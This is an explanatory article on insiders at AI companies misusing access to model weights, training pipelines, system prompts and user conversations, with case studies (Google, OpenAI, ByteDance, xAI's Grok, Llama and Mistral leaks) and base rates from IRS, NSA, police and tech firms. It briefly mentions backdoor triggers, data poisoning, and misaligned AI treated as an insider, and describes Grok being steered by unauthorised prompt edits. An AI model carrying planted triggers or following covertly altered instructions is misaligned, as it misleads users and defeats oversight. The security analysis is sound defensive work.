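# Insider misuse of privileged access to AI model weights and internal state

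## Who counts as an insider, and what counts as misuse

Insider misuse is the deliberate use of authorised access for a purpose that the authorisation does not cover. Examples include a tax clerk opening a neighbour's return and a bank technician copying customer files to sell. At a company that builds large AI models, the people with authorised access include researchers, engineers, contractors and executives. They can reach the model itself, which they could copy or change, and the conversations of everyone who uses it. An outsider would have to break in first. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI systems, lists planted triggers, poisoned training data and stolen models among the acts that legitimate access makes easier.

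### What there is to reach

A large language model consists mostly of many billions of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. In simplified form, each layer takes in a list of numbers x and outputs h = f(Wx + b), where W and b are weights and f is a fixed, simple function. The result h becomes the input of the next layer. Anyone who has W and b for every layer, plus the plan of how the layers connect, can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's monitoring. Needing the plan is hardly an obstacle. RAND, an American policy institute, notes in its 2024 study of how to secure weights that a thief might infer the plan from the structure of the weights.

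A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Developers save many so that they can resume after a crash or compare versions, and an early checkpoint is sometimes at least as valuable a target as the finished model. Some internal versions lack the public version's safety filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) calls these "helpful-only" models and recommends that developers count the people who can use them.

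W and b are the same for every user, while x and h change with every sentence the model processes. These changing values are the model's activations, and they usually vanish within a fraction of a second unless somebody records them. The key-value cache lasts longer. A model uses everything earlier in the conversation to write each new word, and recomputing all of that every time would be wasteful. So the software stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer that uses earlier tokens: a key, which is used to match it with later tokens, and a value, which holds the information they use. "Internal state" means whatever a model computes and stores while it runs, and activations and the cache make up most of it. Both derive from what the user typed, which is reason enough to treat them as private even though neither looks like text.

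### Who holds access

Researchers have the widest everyday access. They train models, adjust them and study their internals, and RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) gives users the full weights. They may also leave untracked copies on other servers. Interpretability work routinely involves recording activations, though normally on test prompts rather than customers' conversations. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) add that researchers also have access to the training pipeline and the selection of training data, and that junior staff's work in all these areas is less visible to the organisation than an executive's actions.

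Infrastructure engineers, who run the machines, may have no business reason to look at weights or conversations, but administrator rights over a server generally give them access to its disks and memory. While a model is serving users, that memory holds its weights, activations and cache.

Many of those machines belong to somebody else. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it gave unreleased weights to nobody outside the company except its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Any Microsoft staff who handled those weights were therefore possible insiders too. A cloud technician is harder to classify, being authorised to access the machine but not the weights on it. It seems right to count the technician as an insider, since the access that makes the theft possible came with the job. RAND's list of risky vendors includes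 code-hosting services, visiting server consultants and cleaners. Contractors who label training data can normally only send prompts to the models they need for their work. At Anthropic, a few of them also used other models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Executives seldom need the weights in front of them. What they have is the authority to override the controls on everyone else.

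It is hard to tell from outside how many insiders a given company has. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report approximate headcounts for each level of access (sending prompts, fine-tuning, holding the weights) to regulators in confidence, because a description of the defences would also help a thief. RAND's recommended limits for a company that wants to withstand insiders give a sense of scale: at most 100 people running their own code against the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 working with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 able to make copies.

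Access can also determine which kind of insider someone is. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, promised protection against "basic" insiders but put "sophisticated" ones out of scope. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. The definition depended on access rather than skill, so even a mediocre engineer with the right permissions counted as sophisticated.

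### From insider threat to misuse

The widely copied official definition comes from the US National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body that President Obama set up by executive order in 2011. Its November 2012 policy, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a US government resource, including personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems. The insider threat is that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". The policy covers contractors, subcontractors and consultants, but not the President or Vice President.

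Other bodies have adjusted the wording. *Govt Best Practices Guide Insider Threat*, from ODNI, the office of the US intelligence director, makes it fit any organisation. One version in the *insider threat* entry of the glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, counts harm to individuals and to other organisations. *Defining Insider Threats*, from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, covers complacent acts as well as malicious ones. INSA (2015), an intelligence-industry association, includes people who "once had" access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the official text to authorised access plus a damaging act and proposes treating AI models as insiders too on that basis, but the insiders discussed here are people.

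The official definition is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another for studying deliberate abuse. It includes the engineer who misconfigures a storage bucket or falls for a phishing email. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to non-malicious insiders like these, but deterrence doesn't work on people who don't know that anything is wrong, and the remedies for error, such as training and safer defaults, differ from those for deliberate abuse. The definition also excludes abuse that causes no measurable harm, such as looking at a stranger's file out of idle curiosity.

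From here on, misuse means deliberately using authorised access for a purpose the authorisation does not cover. This definition excludes unwitting acts and depends on purpose rather than harm. It is a working definition, not a legal one. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an employee who corrupts a model through legitimate access. One drawback of the definition is that investigators have to infer a person's purpose from what they did.

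Misuse covers taking, altering and reading. Taking, which security engineers call exfiltration, means copying weights or a checkpoint out of the place where they are allowed to be. Altering means secretly changing the weights, the data or code that produce them, or the computation as it runs. Reading means looking at what passes through the model, either users' conversations or the internal state derived from them. In information security terms, taking and reading breach confidentiality (keeping a thing secret), while altering breaches integrity (keeping it free of unauthorised or secret changes).

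Taking weights and reading conversations still need separate treatment, because they look so different to a defender. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so moving them is conspicuous. A conversation is a few kilobytes, and an insider can read it on screen without moving it. Know-how is even harder to contain. According to a later RAND report, algorithmic secrets are held in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a chat. Delaney and colleagues also worry about insiders who use a powerful internal model, for example to plan a cyberattack. That is also misuse, but it requires only the ability to send prompts, and the defences against it resemble those against a dangerous customer.

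### Hard cases

An employee on a support or safety team might use their legitimate access to deliberately look up a friend's conversation. The task force's definition would not cover this, because it does not affect the security of the United States, and even NIST's broader wording would require some harm to the friend. It is still misuse, because the company gave staff access to those records to handle complaints or investigate abuse, and the employee used it out of curiosity.

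A researcher who copies a checkpoint to a laptop to work faster has exfiltrated data and probably knows it. Even RAND's benchmark for a company with merely decent security requires weights to stay on servers. But the company granted access for research, and the researcher is using it for that purpose, so under the definition above this is a serious breach of rules and not misuse. The official definition would cover it, because a lost laptop does harm whatever its owner intended. The distinction can be hard to apply in practice, since a researcher in a hurry and a thief may leave identical traces on the day of the copying.

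An outsider who logs in with an employee's stolen password is not an insider, because the outsider has no authorisation, even if the records suggest that the employee was at work. The employee, if careless, is an unwitting insider in the official sense. Many of the same defences still apply, and RAND expects controls aimed at insiders to hinder impostors as well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, reports that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs under stolen identities. They too are impostors, but they are insiders because the employer hired them and issued the account. A former employee whose account still works is not an insider, despite the words "once had" in INSA's definition, because the authorisation ended with the job.

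Whether whistleblowing counts as misuse depends on who decides what an authorisation covers. An employee who copies internal documents to show a regulator acts deliberately and very likely breaks the employer's written policy, but the law can still permit it. The executive order behind the task force bars federal agencies' insider threat programmes from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower statutes protect. Staff at a private AI company depend on whichever statutes cover them. Where the disclosure is lawful, copying the evidence for it is not misuse. That protection would be hard to extend to the weights themselves, which are rarely evidence and which a regulator does not need in order to read internal documents.

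An engineer may be given an improper order, such as to train an undisclosed preference into a model. A manager's instruction authorises the work only if the organisation's rules and the law give the manager the power to order it, and seniority alone does not. A manager who lacks that power has misused access through the engineer who obeys. The engineer is a second insider misusing access if they understood the order and went ahead, perhaps out of fear, but an unwitting instrument if they believed the job was routine.

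### Why they do it

Works on AI security give short, overlapping lists of insiders' motives. Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, while *AI Security Priorities* replaces grievance with financial pressure. Neither list includes curiosity, probably because both works are about theft and sabotage, and curious insiders mostly look at material without taking or altering it.

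Motive does tend to go with a particular act. Insiders who want money are more likely to steal weights, which can be sold, whereas Banerjee and Aarne see little profit for criminals in corrupting a model. Ideology and foreign recruitment can lead to either theft or alteration. An insider's motive can be hard to classify. Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who spied for Moscow, said he did it purely for money, but RAND notes that people who knew him suggested other reasons. Recruiters also deliberately obscure whose interests an insider is serving. RAND explains that they need not reveal whom they work for and can fit the story to the target, so an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast hears from someone who claims to want to slow it down. That employee would sincerely report an ideological motive while working for a foreign state. Other insiders start with a small favour and continue under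 threat of exposure.

These differences affect which safeguards can work. Someone tempted to look up a friend has little to gain and a job to lose, so a credible chance of discovery may well be enough to deter them. A thief who wants money will weigh that chance against the payment, and a person acting from conviction may have accepted discovery in advance. Grievance is sometimes visible beforehand. RAND cites a US Defense Department report in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where a court convicted an employee of exfiltration, though the report records no such warning in the rest. A recruit backed by a foreign service has training, patience and perhaps a way out of the country, and the threat of dismissal means little to them. Limits on what any one employee can access apply whatever the person's motive. Delaney and colleagues quote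 a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic conceded that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet achieved.

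## Recorded cases at AI companies

The fullest public record of an insider at an AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019 and resigned in December 2023. Prosecutors had to prove their case to a jury, and a judge then reviewed their proof and rejected half of it. Most of the other cases rest on one side's account, whether a company's statement, a civil complaint or a criminal charge that has not yet come to trial.

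### Chip designs from Google

Ding wrote software that helped graphics chips run AI workloads efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2024), Google limited its most sensitive designs to employees whose duties related to them, including Ding. He was authorised to access confidential information about the chips, the software platform that manages them and the AI models they run.

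Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account. He copied their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which prosecutors said helped him evade immediate detection. In about June 2022, a Chinese startup offered to make him its chief technology officer for roughly $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By the end of May 2023, he had founded and was running his own company, Zhisuan. He later circulated a document to its chat group proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

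The trial evidence covered more than two thousand pages, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a specialised network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but they contained no model weights. Ding wanted to sell computing power, so the data-centre designs were probably more useful to him than any model.

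Google took about nineteen months to discover the main theft, even though its systems had recorded it. The company logged employees' transfers to outside storage, and both software and human analysts checked its access data for signs of malice. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to another personal account, and within six days a Google investigator was questioning him. Ding said that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. Google seems to have taken no further action for three weeks. Then, on about 29 December, it learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Investigators locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

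Surveillance footage that Google reviewed at about the same time showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China. Google compared badge records with login locations to catch suspicious accounts, so the borrowed badge put false data into that check. Ding's signed statement that no copies remained was also unreliable. According to the government's trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which those dates place after the statement.

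In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, an offence that requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence of such intent or knowledge was insufficient, but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and wrote that at most, late in 2023, Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing.

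*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine, which Miller gives as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department has imposed sanctions on his company, Zhisuan, on the start-up programme that invested in it and on three companies linked to that programme, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. The Chinese commerce ministry objected and denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

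How much damage Ding did is still in dispute. His lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That may have helped Ding at sentencing, but it reflects badly on Google's security. He went unnoticed for nineteen months despite the company's security resources, and a more careful thief might have gone unnoticed for longer.

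### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been convicted. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a former product team engineer, a job that would not obviously require access to weights.

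OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a conference room television. The company concluded that it had been installed on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The room had no camera. Cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to enter it, according to the Associated Press report *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which prosecutors say filmed him entering and looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder in an unattended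 bag elsewhere in the building.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, eleven days after the supposed installation of the recorder. That was much faster than in the Google case, but anyone might come across a recorder in a meeting room, whereas only someone who checks the logs would notice a file transfer. Ordinary company records also held evidence. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had used a workplace tool to make multiple inquiries about building addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. Each inquiry could look routine for an engineer, and their significance may have become clear only after the recorder was found.

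OpenAI fired him. On 13 October, four days after the arrest, a spokesperson said that the company had so far seen no sign that he had improperly opened or removed weights, source code or customers' data, ABC News reported. The statement was based on what OpenAI had found in its own records by then, and outsiders cannot see how complete those records were. It is still useful evidence, because a company that had lost its weights would have taken a serious risk by issuing it while the FBI was still investigating. The statement did not cover other confidential material, such as business plans and research discussions.

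In November, prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had recordings of dozens of meetings at OpenAI, many of which possibly contained trade secrets. Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports in the New York Times and elsewhere, lists customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government among the subjects, and says that he photographed the confidential terms of a deal with another company. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox. The defence disputes that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. In a motion filed that month, his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of either, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*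 (2026). Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over.

The two positions may be compatible. Someone can possess recordings of secrets without any proof that he meant to pass them on, and prosecutors are still trying to establish what Alfozan did with the recordings. It also matters whether he was a participant in the dozens of meetings. US federal wiretap law generally allows people to record conversations they are part of, which may be one reason the charge is still a single count about the hidden device. Under the definition of misuse used here, a participant who secretly keeps recordings for a private purpose is a clearer case than someone who enters a room without permission, because the participant has authorised access to what people say in the meeting and uses it for something else.

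The charge carries up to five years in prison. Constantin's *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (2026) reports that the trial is set for 20 January 2027 before Judge Chhabria, who also tried Ding. It adds that Alfozan is not charged with espionage, although prosecutors have said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November a magistrate judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half himself, and three longtime friends would guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). By 3 December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke the bond because they considered him likely to flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His lawyer said he was complying with every condition.

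### Sabotaged training and rewritten instructions

The best-known allegation of an insider altering a model's training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training runs in a research project. He worked in the technology group for its commercial products, where he could run and edit code alongside the rest of the team. ByteDance later told staff that he had tampered with code during June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its computing resources. The company has not publicly explained how it caught him.

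According to rumours on Chinese social media, the damage involved more than 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. It informed the intern's university, and in November 2024 it sued him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to the company, he denied responsibility. Despite his junior position, he was a skilled researcher. A few weeks after the suit, a paper on image generation that he had led at ByteDance won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference.

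Sabotage of this kind wastes computing time and spoils experiments, and colleagues usually notice it because their runs fail. Nothing ByteDance has said suggests that the intern pursued the different aim of planting a hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise works well.

Employees at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed a model's behaviour by editing its system prompt rather than its weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and anyone who can edit it can change what a chatbot tells millions of people within minutes. In February 2025, users who asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to reveal its instructions found one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who ran engineering, said that an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, thinking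 it would help. The company reversed the change.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about baseball or software. Users noticed the odd replies within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI did not name the person responsible or announce any legal action.

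Both explanations come from xAI alone, which named no employee who could dispute them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the person responsible in each case acted alone or on instructions. That doubt grew in July 2025, when users saw Grok looking up Musk's views before answering contested questions. The February change may not have been misuse in the sense used here, if the employee was allowed to edit the prompt and meant to improve it. The May change is harder to excuse because, by xAI's account, someone deliberately avoided a review. Outsiders noticed the effects of both changes before xAI explained them, since the February instructions were visible on request and the May replies were bizarre. An edit that shifted Grok's answers slightly on one subject might have lasted much longer.

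### Weights leaked by their recipients

Model weights have leaked from AI companies, but in the two best-known cases the company had already given them to outsiders. Meta announced its first Llama models on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. The largest model had 65 billion weights. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan from which anyone could download the whole set, so nobody had to detect the leak.

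Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting copies, but this did little because thousands of people already had the files. Meta continued to give researchers access. No one was publicly identified as the leaker or publicly prosecuted. The leaker may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one. Approved researchers were insiders only in a broad sense. They had authorised access to the weights, and sharing them broke the terms of that access, but they did not work for Meta, so it could not monitor their computers or dismiss them.

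Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hobbyists soon noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best model, which the company offered only as a paid service. Within days, chief executive Arthur Mensch confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked model was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

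The reaction was probably mild because the leaked Mistral model was old and built on weights that Meta had already published. A company whose newest weights leaked in the same way would have far more to lose and would be no better able to recall them.

### Departing staff

Employees who move to a competitor are the most common defendants in ordinary trade-secret disputes, and AI companies have begun to bring such suits. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer who had worked on Grok and accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own devices in late July, shortly after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, and resigned within days. According to xAI, he admitted the copying at a meeting in August and tried to conceal some of it. If xAI's dates are right, it discovered the copying within about three weeks. A federal judge temporarily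 barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had campaigned to hire xAI staff to obtain the company's secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation. The suits concern confidential files and source code, and xAI has not accused anyone of taking Grok's weights.

Suits like these are weaker evidence than a conviction. A company that has just lost an engineer to a competitor has commercial reasons to sue, and the line between a trade secret and what an engineer has learned is often unclear. The cases still suggest that companies should watch closely around the time an engineer resigns. Ding made his last uploads in the month he resigned, and the xAI engineer's alleged copying came days before he resigned. But Ding had taken most of his files long before then, so a company that checked only the last few weeks of a departing employee's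 activity could have missed them.

### Which kinds of misuse have a public example

A frontier laboratory here means a company that trains models among the most capable of their time.

| Kind of misuse | Public cases | Public example at a frontier laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking designs, files or business secrets | Ding at Google (convicted); Alfozan at OpenAI (charged only with the hidden recorder); former xAI engineer (sued) | Yes |
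| Taking weights | Llama and Mistral leaks by outside recipients | Llama only, after Meta had shared it; none by an employee |
| Altering training | ByteDance intern (alleged, in a research project) | No |
| Altering a live model's instructions | Grok's system prompt, by xAI's account | Yes |
| Secretly altering a finished model's weights | None | No |
| Reading users' conversations or internal state without a proper purpose | None | No |

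The recorder at OpenAI belongs in the first row rather than the last because it would have captured conversations between executives, not data passing through a model. There is no well-documented public case of an employee at a frontier laboratory reading users' conversations out of curiosity or for gain.

An incident becomes public only if the company detects it and somebody then discloses it. Suppose a company detects a fraction d of incidents, a fraction p of those become public, and incidents are independent. The chance that the public hears of none of n incidents is then (1 − dp)ⁿ. Nobody outside the companies knows the true values of d and p, but if they were, for example, one half and one fifth, there would be a 59 per cent chance that the public would hear of none of five incidents.

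The cases suggest that p is low. Outsiders saw the leaked weights and Grok's strange replies, so Meta, Mistral and xAI had little choice but to respond. ByteDance spoke only after rumours spread, two months after it had dismissed its intern. The Google and OpenAI cases became public through criminal charges, and the xAI engineer's case through a lawsuit that served his former employer's interests. In none of these cases did a company volunteer an embarrassing incident that it could have kept quiet, and the law seldom requires companies to do so. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, requires large developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, and those reports go to the state in confidence.

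For reading, d is probably low as well. An employee who looks up an acquaintance's conversation leaves the file in place and the model unchanged, and the acquaintance has no way of noticing. If a manager does find out, it is easy to dismiss the employee quietly. We can therefore infer very little from the empty row about how often reading happens, and records from institutions that have audited their staff for decades are a better guide. A lack of reports is more informative about weights posted openly, because thousands of hobbyists would recognise a leading model within days, as they did with Mistral's. They would not find weights that a thief sold to one buyer or kept for private use.

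## How often authorised users abuse their access

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), says it has worked since 1972 to catch people who look up taxpayers' records without an official reason. Congress made this a crime in 1997. Two government reviews together give the number of violations the IRS has proved and the number of people who could have committed them. Intelligence agencies, police forces and technology companies have also disclosed counts of violations, but mostly without the number of people who had access, which is needed to calculate a rate.

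### Tax records

The IRS closed 1,694 cases in fiscal years 2012 to 2021 in which investigators suspected an employee of wilful unauthorised access to tax information, according to *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022) by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. The IRS substantiated 462 of these cases, found no proof in 852, and left 380 unresolved because the employee had resigned, retired or otherwise left before managers reached a decision.

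A case could start with a report from a colleague, who was required to report anything suspicious, or with a complaint from the public. Analysts in the IRS's cybersecurity office and at the Treasury's inspector general for tax also searched access records for lookups that didn't fit an employee's work. The inspector general's investigators then interviewed the taxpayer and the employee's supervisor and passed the evidence to the IRS, where managers and personnel staff decided whether the employee had broken the rules. The investigation and the decision together took 464 days on average. The 462 cases are therefore only those that somebody noticed and managers considered proven. GAO points out that an employee is not cleared just because a case could not be substantiated.

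Some of the 462 cases were probably minor, because the offence includes failed attempts and the rules forbid staff to open their own records or those of relatives and close friends. In 27 of the 462, about 6 per cent, the IRS found that the employee had also unlawfully disclosed the information. In another 22 cases, it substantiated disclosure but not unauthorised access, presumably in part because some of those employees had a good reason to open the record but no right to pass it on. Both disclosure figures may be too low. The IRS's data contained 1,229 cases with a general code for disclosure, but GAO could confirm only 204 of them as involving tax information because confidentiality rules kept its auditors from reading the files.

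Rank made little difference at the IRS, where managers were about 9 per cent of the workforce and committed just under 10 per cent of the access violations. Newer staff committed fewer violations than their numbers would suggest. Between 2015 and 2021, people with less than six years' service made up 22 per cent of employees and about 16 per cent of violators. Violations were more common among employees whose jobs involved more work with taxpayers' files. The division that processes individual returns had 42 per cent of the staff and 58 per cent of the cases, which IRS officials attributed to its employees' greater access.

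GAO did not count contractors, the agency's own lawyers or officials elsewhere in government who can see tax data.

### Intercepted communications

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, has reported far fewer violations. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described all 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003 in which someone had intentionally misused the agency's interception powers. Two more investigations were still open. The targets seem to have included a current or former partner in eight of the 12 cases, and one man looked up a whole country's telephone numbers to help him learn the language.

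The letter is more useful for its account of how each case came to light. Five were discovered through the employee's own admission or a polygraph test, and one because a woman told a colleague she suspected her lover of listening to her calls. Reviews of the query logs uncovered four, and a compliance office reported another. The inspector general did not explain how the last case was discovered. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reported at the time that only two of the 12 had clearly come from an audit or other internal check, but the letter mentions audits in four.

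Audits could catch abuse quickly. A serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a review at his site found the queries four days later. Other abuse went undetected for years. The man whose lover grew suspicious had been listening to women's calls since about 1998, and the complaint reached investigators in 2003. Another employee looked up his girlfriend's telephone records in 2004 and told nobody until 2011, when he was about to take a polygraph. The inspector general did not say that an audit had uncovered any of the seven cases involving civilian employees posted abroad. Seven cases are few, but they suggest that audits missed a good deal of abuse at foreign sites and that the true total was well above 12.

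The inspector general did not say how many people could run such searches. The Center for Public Integrity observed that a total this low could mean either that NSA staff are unusually disciplined or that the agency is bad at catching misuse.

### Police databases

American police officers can look up criminal histories, home addresses and vehicle records in seconds, and nobody keeps a national tally of how often they do so for private reasons. In 2016 the Associated Press tried to compile one by requesting disciplinary records from all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments. *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* reports that from 2013 to 2015 there were more than 325 instances in which an officer or other employee was fired, was suspended or resigned over database misuse, more than 250 reprimands and other lesser sanctions, and more than 90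 cases of unspecified discipline.

The reporters called their tally an undercount, and the replies they received support that. Some departments sent nothing and some states refused. Florida reported about 400 violations of its driver database in two years but did not say what the officers had done or whether anyone had punished them, so most of those violations cannot be in the total. The tally also overcounts in some ways. It includes some officers who had only looked themselves up, and it may count the same California officer more than once because the state's records did not identify officers.

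Counting also fails for the more basic reason that an officer enters the same kind of query to check a stranger's number plate as to check the plate of an ex-wife's boyfriend. An Illinois database administrator told the reporters that if officers at one agency made 10,000 queries in a month, she could not tell an improper one from the rest unless somebody complained.

Estimates of misuse depend heavily on whether someone counts punishments or examines the searches themselves. In 2013, auditors in Minnesota reviewed use of the state's driver database and found that more than half of the 11,000 people with access had made searches that looked questionable. Many of those searches must have had an innocent explanation, but if even one in fifty of those users had done something wrong, that would be 1 per cent of everyone with access.

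### Technology companies

A social network's store of private messages is the closest parallel to an AI company's store of conversations. Facebook fired 52 people between January 2014 and August 2015 for using their access to user data for personal reasons, according to Newshub's *Facebook employees accessed user data to check up on women* (2021), which summarises a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. About 16,000 employees had access to user data in 2015. According to the extract quoted in Pixel Envy's *In a Period of Eighteen Months, Over Fifty Facebook Engineers Were Fired*, most of the 52 were men who looked up women they were interested in, and most did little more than look. One engineer used the data to track a woman to her new hotel after they had argued on holiday.

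Facebook said it had dismissed every employee it found improperly accessing data, so the number of dismissals should be close to the number of offenders it caught, but is much less likely to be close to the total number of offenders. Alex Stamos, then its security chief, reportedly warned that hundreds more might have gone unnoticed, according to Fox Business' *Facebook reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users*.

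Google dismissed 36 people for security-related reasons in 2020, according to an internal document described in Vice's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*. The person who leaked it gave figures of 26 for 2019 and 18 for 2018. Of the allegations in 2020, 86 per cent involved mishandling confidential information, for example by sending internal material to outsiders, and 10 per cent involved misuse of systems, a category that includes looking at users' data. Google replied that most of the cases concerned company secrets and that it tightly restricted access to user data. In 2010, it had dismissed an engineer for reading the call logs and chat transcripts of teenagers he knew.

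Around 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors within about a year for improperly taking over users' accounts, some allegedly in return for bribes, according to TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts*. Some were contract security guards with access to an internal tool for helping people locked out of their accounts. Nobody has published the number of people who could use that tool.

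### From counts to a rate

The IRS proved 462 violations in ten years, or 46.2 a year. TIGTA's *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information, Investigating Unauthorized Access* (2024), a memorandum from the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports that 86,290 active employees had access to at least one of the IRS's sensitive systems on 13 July 2023. Dividing the annual violations by this headcount gives 5.4 violations per 10,000 person-years, where one person-year is one person holding access for one year.

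The violations date from 2012 to 2021, but the headcount is from 2023. This mismatch makes a fairly small difference. If the average number of employees with access during the earlier decade was between 70,000 and 100,000, the rate was between 4.6 and 6.6. The number of investigations per year also changed little. TIGTA investigated 1,028 cases between October 2017 and July 2023, about 178 a year, while the IRS closed 169 a year in GAO's period. The 380 unresolved cases are a bigger source of uncertainty. If all of those employees had been guilty, the rate would be 9.8.

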